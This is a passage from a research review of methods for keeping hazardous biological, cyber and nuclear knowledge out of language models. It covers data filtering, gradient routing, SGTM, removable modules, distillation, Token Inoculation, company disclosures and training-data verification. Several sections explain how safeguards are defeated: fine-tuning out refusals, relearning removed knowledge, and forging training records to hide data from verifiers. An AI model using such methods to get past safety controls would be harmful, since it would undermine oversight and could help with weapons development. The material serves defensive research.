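| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species or evade detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
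| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. For the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computing facility and receive only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, though not for training large AI models. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Unlike US policy on dual-use research, the rules would also apply to laboratories that take no government money.

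Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues instead describe an endorsement of data controls in general, made at a conference marking 50 years since geneticists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. A shorter version of the proposal, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues' *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), appeared in *Science*. In contrast to the proposal, the White House's Genesis Mission is a plan to train AI systems on very large collections of scientific data.

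A University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal raises the objection that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak, in the post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The framework's designers anticipated this and would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But nobody knows in the first days whether an outbreak is significant, and someone would still have to decide to lift the restrictions. The failed attempt to share the H5N1 details gives little reason to expect a quick decision.

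It is also unclear how much data the controls would need to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They leave the Board to replace the phrase with something more exact.

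In their protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data. The 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. It did not infer the missing families from neighbouring ones, unlike GPT-3.5, which had inferred the names of hidden cities. Controls on a few dangerous families could therefore work without seriously hindering research on the others.

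The results support the proposal less on timing. Its controls would apply only to newly created data, and the proteins that restored the filtered models were already public, so the controls would not have prevented that recovery. They could protect only knowledge that laboratories have yet to produce, such as measurements of what particular mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially valuable for training dangerous models, because a sequence alone reveals little about how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. The unfiltered protein models also did this to a modest degree, and larger ones did it better.

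## Methods that separate hazardous knowledge during training

Unlike proteins, web pages don't come with labels, so a filter for ordinary text misses some hazardous documents. A missed document then trains the whole model, and nobody can tell afterwards which weights it changed.

Several research teams have tried to limit the harm from missed documents by controlling where the model stores hazardous knowledge. The model trains on everything, but hazardous text mostly changes one small group of weights, which the developer deletes or switches off after training.

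### Gradient routing

After a model predicts a token in training, the program works backwards through the layers and calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It uses these numbers, called gradients, to adjust the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying some of the gradients by a number that depends on the text. If the number is 1, the text trains that part of the model as usual. If it is 0, the text teaches that part little or nothing. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

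One method for removing a subject starts by adding extra neurons to some of the model's layers. It then trains the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget set, it lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning. Finally, it deletes the extra neurons and fine-tunes the model very briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

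They tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. Filtering resisted retraining best when they labelled all of them, and gradient routing did no better than RMU, the unlearning method, after they corrected for general damage to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

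Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with missing labels to what they call "absorption". Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the errors on those stories, so the rest of the model learns less from them. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely associated with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

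Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons hurt the model's predictions of ordinary educational text even more than its predictions of biology papers. Fine-tuning repaired most of this damage. After further retraining on two biology texts, the loss was 0.18 higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The method had evidently separated some of the knowledge, but retraining on two texts is a very weak attempt to recover it.

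### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed how the blocking works with a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The earlier version stopped the error signal partway back through the model, which also disturbed learning in the layers before that point. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for weights that the text is not allowed to change.

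SGTM reserves a small part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The developer sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Weights used to read it | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
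| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The last row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets them to zero.

In a first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training text included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text leaked into the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. The leaked share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. These figures may understate the leakage, because the researchers left out a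 correction here that they used elsewhere. Without it, the measurement can understate what a model has learned if deletion makes the model assign extremely low probabilities to some words.

The second test was closer to real filtering. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial errors, since articles on other subjects already contain some biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

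The results are reported as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict the same text equally well. The goal is a high penalty on biology text and a low one on all other text.

| Subject | Weak filter | SGTM | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | 5% | −15% |

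SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It preserved more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one. The paper gives the penalty on general knowledge as 6% in one place and 5% in another. Both figures understate the difference between SGTM and filtering, because the filtered models trained on more articles about other subjects in place of those removed, which made them better at general knowledge than the unfiltered model. That gain would be much smaller for weapons-related text, which is probably far rarer than biology is on Wikipedia.

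To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 92 million each. Wikipedia's biology articles total about 137 million tokens, so the filtered and SGTM models each needed the equivalent of more than 60% of them. The strictly filtered and SGTM models' advantage over RMU was about sevenfold, which is between the 1.5-fold and more than tenfold advantages that earlier studies found for filtering documents.

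SGTM's small lead over the weak filter disappeared when the researchers compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match the SGTM model's general knowledge. The SGTM model also relearned biology faster at first, which suggests to the researchers that it had lost some of that knowledge only superficially. On this evidence, SGTM resists relearning about as well as filtering does, and its advantage is that it copes better with bad labels.

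A developer could keep a copy of the model from before the deletion for trusted users. In the main experiment, however, this copy would have performed poorly on biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights cut that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. The developer therefore has to trade off the copy's performance on biology against the thoroughness of the removal.

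The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all these results measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can answer hazardous questions. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, would fail against a user who pastes hazardous text into the prompt. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, a common design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in these models.

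SGTM may also be useful as preparation for unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models trained with SGTM for between none and all of their training steps, to vary how much the two kinds of knowledge overlapped. Unlearning did more collateral damage in the models where the two overlapped more.

### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method designed around trusted users. With GRAM, a company can offer five combinations of knowledge from one training run, whereas filtering would require pretraining five models.

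GRAM adds several small modules beside the main processing block in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the combined output is

core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + … + *m*₄ × module₄(*h*),

where *h* is the input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A virology paper passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time. General text passes through the core, and a fifth of the time also through a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

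The researchers measure the results with a compute ratio. They first record how the loss of an ordinary model falls as it trains on all the data. For any other model, the ratio on a given subject is then

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs to match the other model's loss ÷ steps it needs to reach its own final loss.

A compute ratio of 0.60 on virology means that a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should know and 0 for those it shouldn't. Even a perfectly filtered model stays well above 0, because knowing English and general science helps it predict any paper. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a model at 0.60 may predict only slightly worse than one at 1. A compute penalty of 40% means much the same thing, but Shilov and colleagues calculated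 their penalties from models of different sizes, so the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable.

The most important test of how the methods handle bad labels used models with 400 million weights and removed the labels from half the training data. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM let it update every part of the model. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. To get good results in this test, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from about a tenth of the size of the main block to about an eightieth. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

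Having only half the labels is a severe handicap, but the test was easy in one respect, because the labelled half contained plenty of documents like the unlabelled ones. A real filter tends to miss documents that look different from those it learned to recognise, and absorption may work less well for these. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments with monitors that have systematic blind spots, in models with up to 8 billion weights. But these experiments concern bad behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, and they add modules to an already pretrained model.

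With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to filtering's in models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, both methods produced a wider gap from the ordinary model on the removed subjects, with little change on general text. This is encouraging for filtering too, since it was unclear whether larger models would make up for missing text. The scaling results cover only the version that kept virology and removed the other three subjects, with just one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

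A simpler alternative to GRAM is to pretrain a model on filtered text, freeze it, and then fine-tune a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. When the labels were complete, this did about as well as GRAM for the same amount of computation, but unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. When half the labels were missing, the adapters gave no protection against the unlabelled text, and the ratio on sensitive subjects was 0.85, the same as for filtering.

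GRAM is the most flexible of these methods for giving trusted users access. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine maker and leave it off for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations. A developer could also delete the modules before releasing an open-weight model. GRAM's resistance to relearning is less certain, because the simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens of each subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack would probably recover some of the knowledge. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

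### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then distills it into a model with new weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues had found that when a student with random initial weights copied a teacher that had never seen the unwanted material, the student was slow to learn that material later. They then tried teachers that had unlearned the material through RMU or one of two other methods.

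The students took much longer than their teachers to relearn Korean or multiplication, and in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on filtered data. A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed mostly stays behind in the teacher's weights. The method also required labeling less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in these experiments.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They set

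new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. Raising α from 0 towards 1 erases more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. That is in addition to the cost of training the original model, so the method mainly suits a developer who already has one, and it costs least for a developer who was going to distil it anyway. Trusted users could keep the original.

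The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. On a 2-billion-weight model and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They expect a company with more computing power to do better, but nobody has shown this. A student model also depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU had damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction while leaving some multiplication, and its student resisted relearning less well than the other students. The knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found in unlearned models would presumably pass to a student too.

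### Marking hazardous text instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, reject the aim of removing hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, continues the pretraining of a finished model on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company that serves the model leaves the marker out for ordinary users.

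Token Inoculation cut a 14-billion-weight model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's average on a selection of MMLU subjects, including virology, fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same questions cut the WMDP score to 1.9%, but it also cut the MMLU average to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions. RMU came close to Token Inoculation, with 22.9% on WMDP and 72.7% on MMLU.

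The difference from RMU was larger when the models answered in their own words. The RMU model almost never refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but in 13.8% of its replies, at least one of three judge models still found potentially useful hazardous detail, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. Collateral loss was still substantial, since the Token Inoculation model refused 30% of ordinary virology questions.

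Trusted users lose almost no performance. When the company inserted the marker at the start of the model's reply, the model scored 80.4% on the hazardous questions, slightly above the original model's score. Users who typed the marker into their own questions did not gain access, and the model refused them slightly more often than without it.

Lee, Han and Yun also argue that a model needs hazardous knowledge in order to refuse precisely. They varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%, and the models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions well without having learned medicine, which seems to contradict the argument, but its trouble telling branches of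 medicine apart fits it.

Token Inoculation deliberately leaves all the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection once someone can download and fine-tune the model. Lee, Han and Yun intend it only for closed models and suggest that an open-weight release would also need other defences. They haven't tried marking text from the start of pretraining. Their way of choosing which sentences to mark is also crude. It scores each sentence by how closely its wording resembles a list of laboratory terms, and it marked about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers. A company that wanted to change which text counts as hazardous would have to mark the text and train the model again.

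## What developers have done and reported

A few developers of leading language models report filtering hazardous text out of their pretraining data. No major developer appears to have reported using unlearning to remove weapons knowledge from a model it released. The accounts of filtering are rarely longer than a sentence or two, but OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have published comparisons that give some idea of how much effect the filtering had.

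### What the companies disclose

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data of its two open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters it had made for GPT-4o. In the model card, OpenAI does not explain how the filters work or report how much harmful text they removed and how much they missed.

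Anthropic is vaguer about its released models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, it mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication (removing repeated text) and classification. It uses nearly the same words on its Transparency Hub for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The classification could be meant to find weapons text or, just as plausibly, spam.

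Google and Meta mention filtering out personal information and sexual material, but not weapons knowledge, in the documents they published with their open-weight models Gemma 3 (2025) and Llama 3 (2024).

A company may filter its training data without saying so. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says she thinks companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. She says of filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." The developers of Evo 2, by contrast, named the group of viruses they left out of its training data.

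### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Besides reusing the GPT-4o filters, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) checked whether this had made the larger gpt-oss model worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide either model's biology knowledge.

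They expected o4-mini to do better on the biology tests, but the two models did about equally well. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". In his series of posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026), lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, finds this hard to reconcile with the positive results from that study and from Anthropic.

This is probably partly because OpenAI tested a much milder filter. Halving the number of biology documents in the training data still leaves most of their facts somewhere in it, because textbooks, papers and websites repeat one another. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was meant to remove every document on its subject. OpenAI also compared two separately developed models, which could perform differently on biology for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the CBRN filters.

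Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss until it refused almost no requests, then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking.

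In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The extra training on hacking made little difference, and the model scored below o3 on every hacking test.

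OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field, even after this training. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents the CBRN filters had removed, might have made the model more capable. They didn't try it, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the filter contributed to the reassuring result. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web, and a filter on pretraining data would do little about either.

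The release decision also depended partly on a comparison with other open models, some of which already scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging releases this way. Successive open models can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each adds only a little to what is already available.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

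In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from training while keeping general coding skills. British and American government evaluators had already tested the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

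*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a close reading of Moonshot's announcement, explains that the model's hacking ability grew during training, although nobody at the company had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between the bulk of pretraining and the final training. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both.

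It then tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for two other models as well:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
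| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download.

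Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says some closed models released at least three months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro, and that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that nobody else inspects. By Moonshot's figures, the removal made a real difference, putting the model below an existing open rival that it would otherwise have beaten. But the standard of not extending the frontier becomes easier to meet each time someone releases a better model.

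Two things help explain why this filter did so little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained it further after pretraining, so it had probably learned a good deal about security before the removal began. Rathi and Radford found that a filter was about ten times less effective when they switched it on after 40% of pretraining. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so success depended more on skill at reading and writing programs, which Moonshot deliberately preserved, than on knowing facts about particular attacks.

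### Anthropic's argument against relying on filtering

The most detailed argument against filtering from inside a leading company is a post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic. Wei wrote in the first half of 2026 that the company had looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. He acknowledged that filtering would still offer protection if someone got past a model's refusals or stole its weights.

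Anthropic found that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do. Broader filters had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. This would make the models much less useful for science, and Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss.

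Wei also objected that models increasingly do their own research with tools such as web search, so they depend less on what they learned in pretraining. Anthropic had tried filtering this kind of data too, but that did not give it enough assurance against misuse. The company relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations according to written rules. It can update these when someone finds a new way around them, whereas a change to a pretraining filter takes effect only in the next model. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for threats other than weapons.

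Wei gave no figures. The post surprised some readers because Anthropic had published an encouraging study of filtering in August 2025, but perhaps very little had changed since then. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested lowered the score on hazardous questions by 2.9 points, which is a clear experimental result but a "relatively small" effect for a company trying to stop weapons development. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the point about search, since browsing accounted for much of the simulated attacker's gain.

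One commenter on Wei's post added that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stricter safeguards for models that might substantially help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. According to the commenter, the filtered model was not conclusively below the threshold. Anthropic's system card confirms part of this account, because the company released Opus 4 under the Level 3 standard. But the card's description of the training data, which uses the single word "classification", does not confirm that Anthropic filtered weapons text or explain why it would have done so.

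### A co-author's reply

O'Brien replied to Wei that anecdotes from leading companies are useful, but that this one lacked the details readers would need to judge it. Wei had not said whether the filter was a simple list of terms or had several stages, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real research tasks. It was also unclear which experiments Anthropic had run and which results it had extrapolated from simpler ones.

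Much of the collateral loss that worried Wei could come from what replaced the removed documents, or from training on less text, but this detail is missing. The *Deep Ignorance* team replaced its filtered documents with extra general biology, and O'Brien reports that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A company that used ordinary web pages instead might see a larger loss and blame the filter. O'Brien also suggested fine-tuning the model on safe material to repair any remaining damage.

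The *Deep Ignorance* models kept their college-level biology, but this only partly addresses Wei's point, because a company that sells its models to laboratories cares about the work of professional virologists, which is far more advanced. O'Brien expects precise removal to be difficult with simple filters, but thinks researchers don't yet know enough to tell how precise a better filter could be.

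To serve scientists, O'Brien proposes that a company build two models from one pretraining run. The company would first pretrain a model on filtered data and turn it into an assistant for the general public. O'Brien guesses this assistant would suit more than 99% of users, and it might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The company would then continue pretraining a copy of the pretrained model on the text the filter had removed, and offer this version only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

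This arrangement answers the objection about science well if only a few, easily identified people need the dangerous knowledge. It costs much less than two full pretraining runs, but more than serving everyone the same model behind a classifier. The company would have to guard the removed text carefully, since an effective filter gathers hazardous documents in one place. An outsider with the filtered model's weights and suitable text could use the same method, so the arrangement is much safer for a company that keeps its weights private.

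The two-model plan doesn't stop a model from finding dangerous knowledge through search. Another participant in the discussion imagined a filter that removed all of that knowledge, damaged nothing else and withstood every attack. Even then, a model with search could look the knowledge up. The developer would need to train the model not to do so or monitor its conversations, and a developer who could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

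The argument is sound if those other safeguards are reliable. None of them is perfect, so a filter can still be useful as a second obstacle, particularly if someone steals the weights and runs the model without monitoring. How much the filter helps depends on whether a model that has to look everything up can guide a user through difficult laboratory work as well as one trained on the subject. The published filtering experiments did not test this.

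Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. The finding is evidence against another commenter's suggestion that filtering might matter less in more capable models because they can infer what is missing. O'Brien considers a study of larger models the best way to settle many of the open questions. Geodesic Research, a laboratory O'Brien is building, wanted to run one with EleutherAI but lacked the computing power, and hoped to do so in the second half of 2026. Anthropic could presumably answer the question sooner by publishing the work it has already done.

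O'Brien put the most emphasis on open-weight models. A debate about what scientists would lose makes sense for a model like Claude, because Anthropic can fall back on refusals and classifiers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

By autumn 2026, however, O'Brien was warning that filtering isn't enough for open weights either, because attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 it had seemed reasonable to discount attackers who already had the relevant documents, since a chatbot would add little to what they could read themselves. That no longer seemed right to O'Brien, who already knew how to program but still got enormous help from AI agents running experiments around the clock.

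O'Brien also described Moonshot's results as "pretty weak" and feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another participant asked which companies he meant, because they had seen very little about filtering from open-model developers. Both concerns can be right, since few developers discuss filtering, and a headline about reduced hacking ability can give readers more confidence than a fall from 90.5% to 81.0% justifies.

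### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Like filters, the classifiers that Anthropic prefers require someone to decide what counts as hazardous. A company can do this for biology by hiring virologists and reading the published literature, but the most important information about nuclear weapons is secret, and American law restricts who may have it. A company that worked out an accurate list of nuclear secrets for its filter might be creating Restricted Data.

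In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic built and tested the classifier using the agency's indicators of what should cause concern. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and had begun using the classifier on conversations with Claude.

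The agency could help in this way without handing over weapon designs. A student asking how a reactor works and someone seeking help with a bomb may use many of the same words, but the agency's specialists know which questions are warning signs. Even a list of those signs, though, can reveal something about the secrets behind it. The bibliography that the department's reviewers cut from the Nth Country report raised a similar problem.

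Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations, and Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that does best on invented documents may not be the best filter for real ones. The indicators could in principle also help a developer filter pretraining data, which would be more useful for open-weight models. But the developer would have to trust the agency about which public texts to remove, and the agency might be reluctant to identify them.

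## How far each claim of removal can be checked

Outsiders have mostly had to trust what developers say they removed. To check a claim, they must know whether the developer means that it did not train the model on certain text or that the finished model does not know certain information. The second claim matters more for safety. Neither implies the other, since a model can infer a fact from text the filter let through, and a developer can train on a text and then try to remove what the model learned from it.

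### Proving what a model trained on

To confirm that a developer left certain text out of the training data, an outsider needs that data, the filter, and proof that the weights were trained on no other data.

Few developers release even their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, training order and intermediate versions of its OLMo 2 models. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used this release in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They searched about 9 terabytes of OLMo 2's training data for documents they had expected to be new to the model, and discarded 156 that shared at least 40 consecutive words with the data. They also reran the last stage of training with the same text in the same order. O'Brien and colleagues released the models, data and filter code from *Deep Ignorance*. They report that none of the leading developers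 that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it or how they judged the result.

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used only that dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. It builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which lets someone show that they did the computation behind a model. Proof-of-Learning only has to stop cheats who want to use less computation than honest training requires, while Choi and colleagues wanted to stop a developer who has plenty of computing power and wants to hide something about the training.

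In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier retrains a few segments between checkpoints and compares the results. Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier also uses a cheaper test, based on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text *d*,

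memorisation of *d* = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*.

If the developer's account is true, this value is highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. Running these tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

A dishonest developer might instead forge the training record. Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer could replace a batch of examples in the record with a different batch that moves the weights almost identically. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a model could then appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues counter this by calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes the entire order, so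 the developer can't pick convenient replacements afterwards.

However, the scheme is weakest against the lie that matters most for filtering, which is training on hazardous text without reporting it. The memorisation test can't find such text because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Retraining would expose a large addition, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape. Suppose that a run has 100 segments, the developer hid hazardous text in two of them, and the verifier retrains five at random. The chance of picking at least one of the two is

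1 − (95 × 94) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 10%.

The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't list the data from that stage in advance. Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking ability to reinforcement learning.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the work of verification to the developer. A program running alongside training records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, and replays randomly chosen updates to check them. Each log entry depends on the one before, so an edited entry no longer matches those that follow. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. But the verifier must be able to see the training data for the method to protect against a developer who falsely claims to have left a text out. The practical version also assumes that developers can't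 tamper with a disguised program on their own computers.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for such trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition model. At that speed, proving the 131,130 steps behind each *Deep Ignorance* model would take nearly four years, and each of those steps involves far more computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a narrower proof that a designated authority had approved the dataset. This could suit hazardous subjects, since the authority could inspect the text in private, but everyone else would have to trust its inspection.

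According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), proving that a developer had not used certain data was an unsolved problem. It is still unsolved for any developer that keeps its data private.

### Looking for traces of a document in the model

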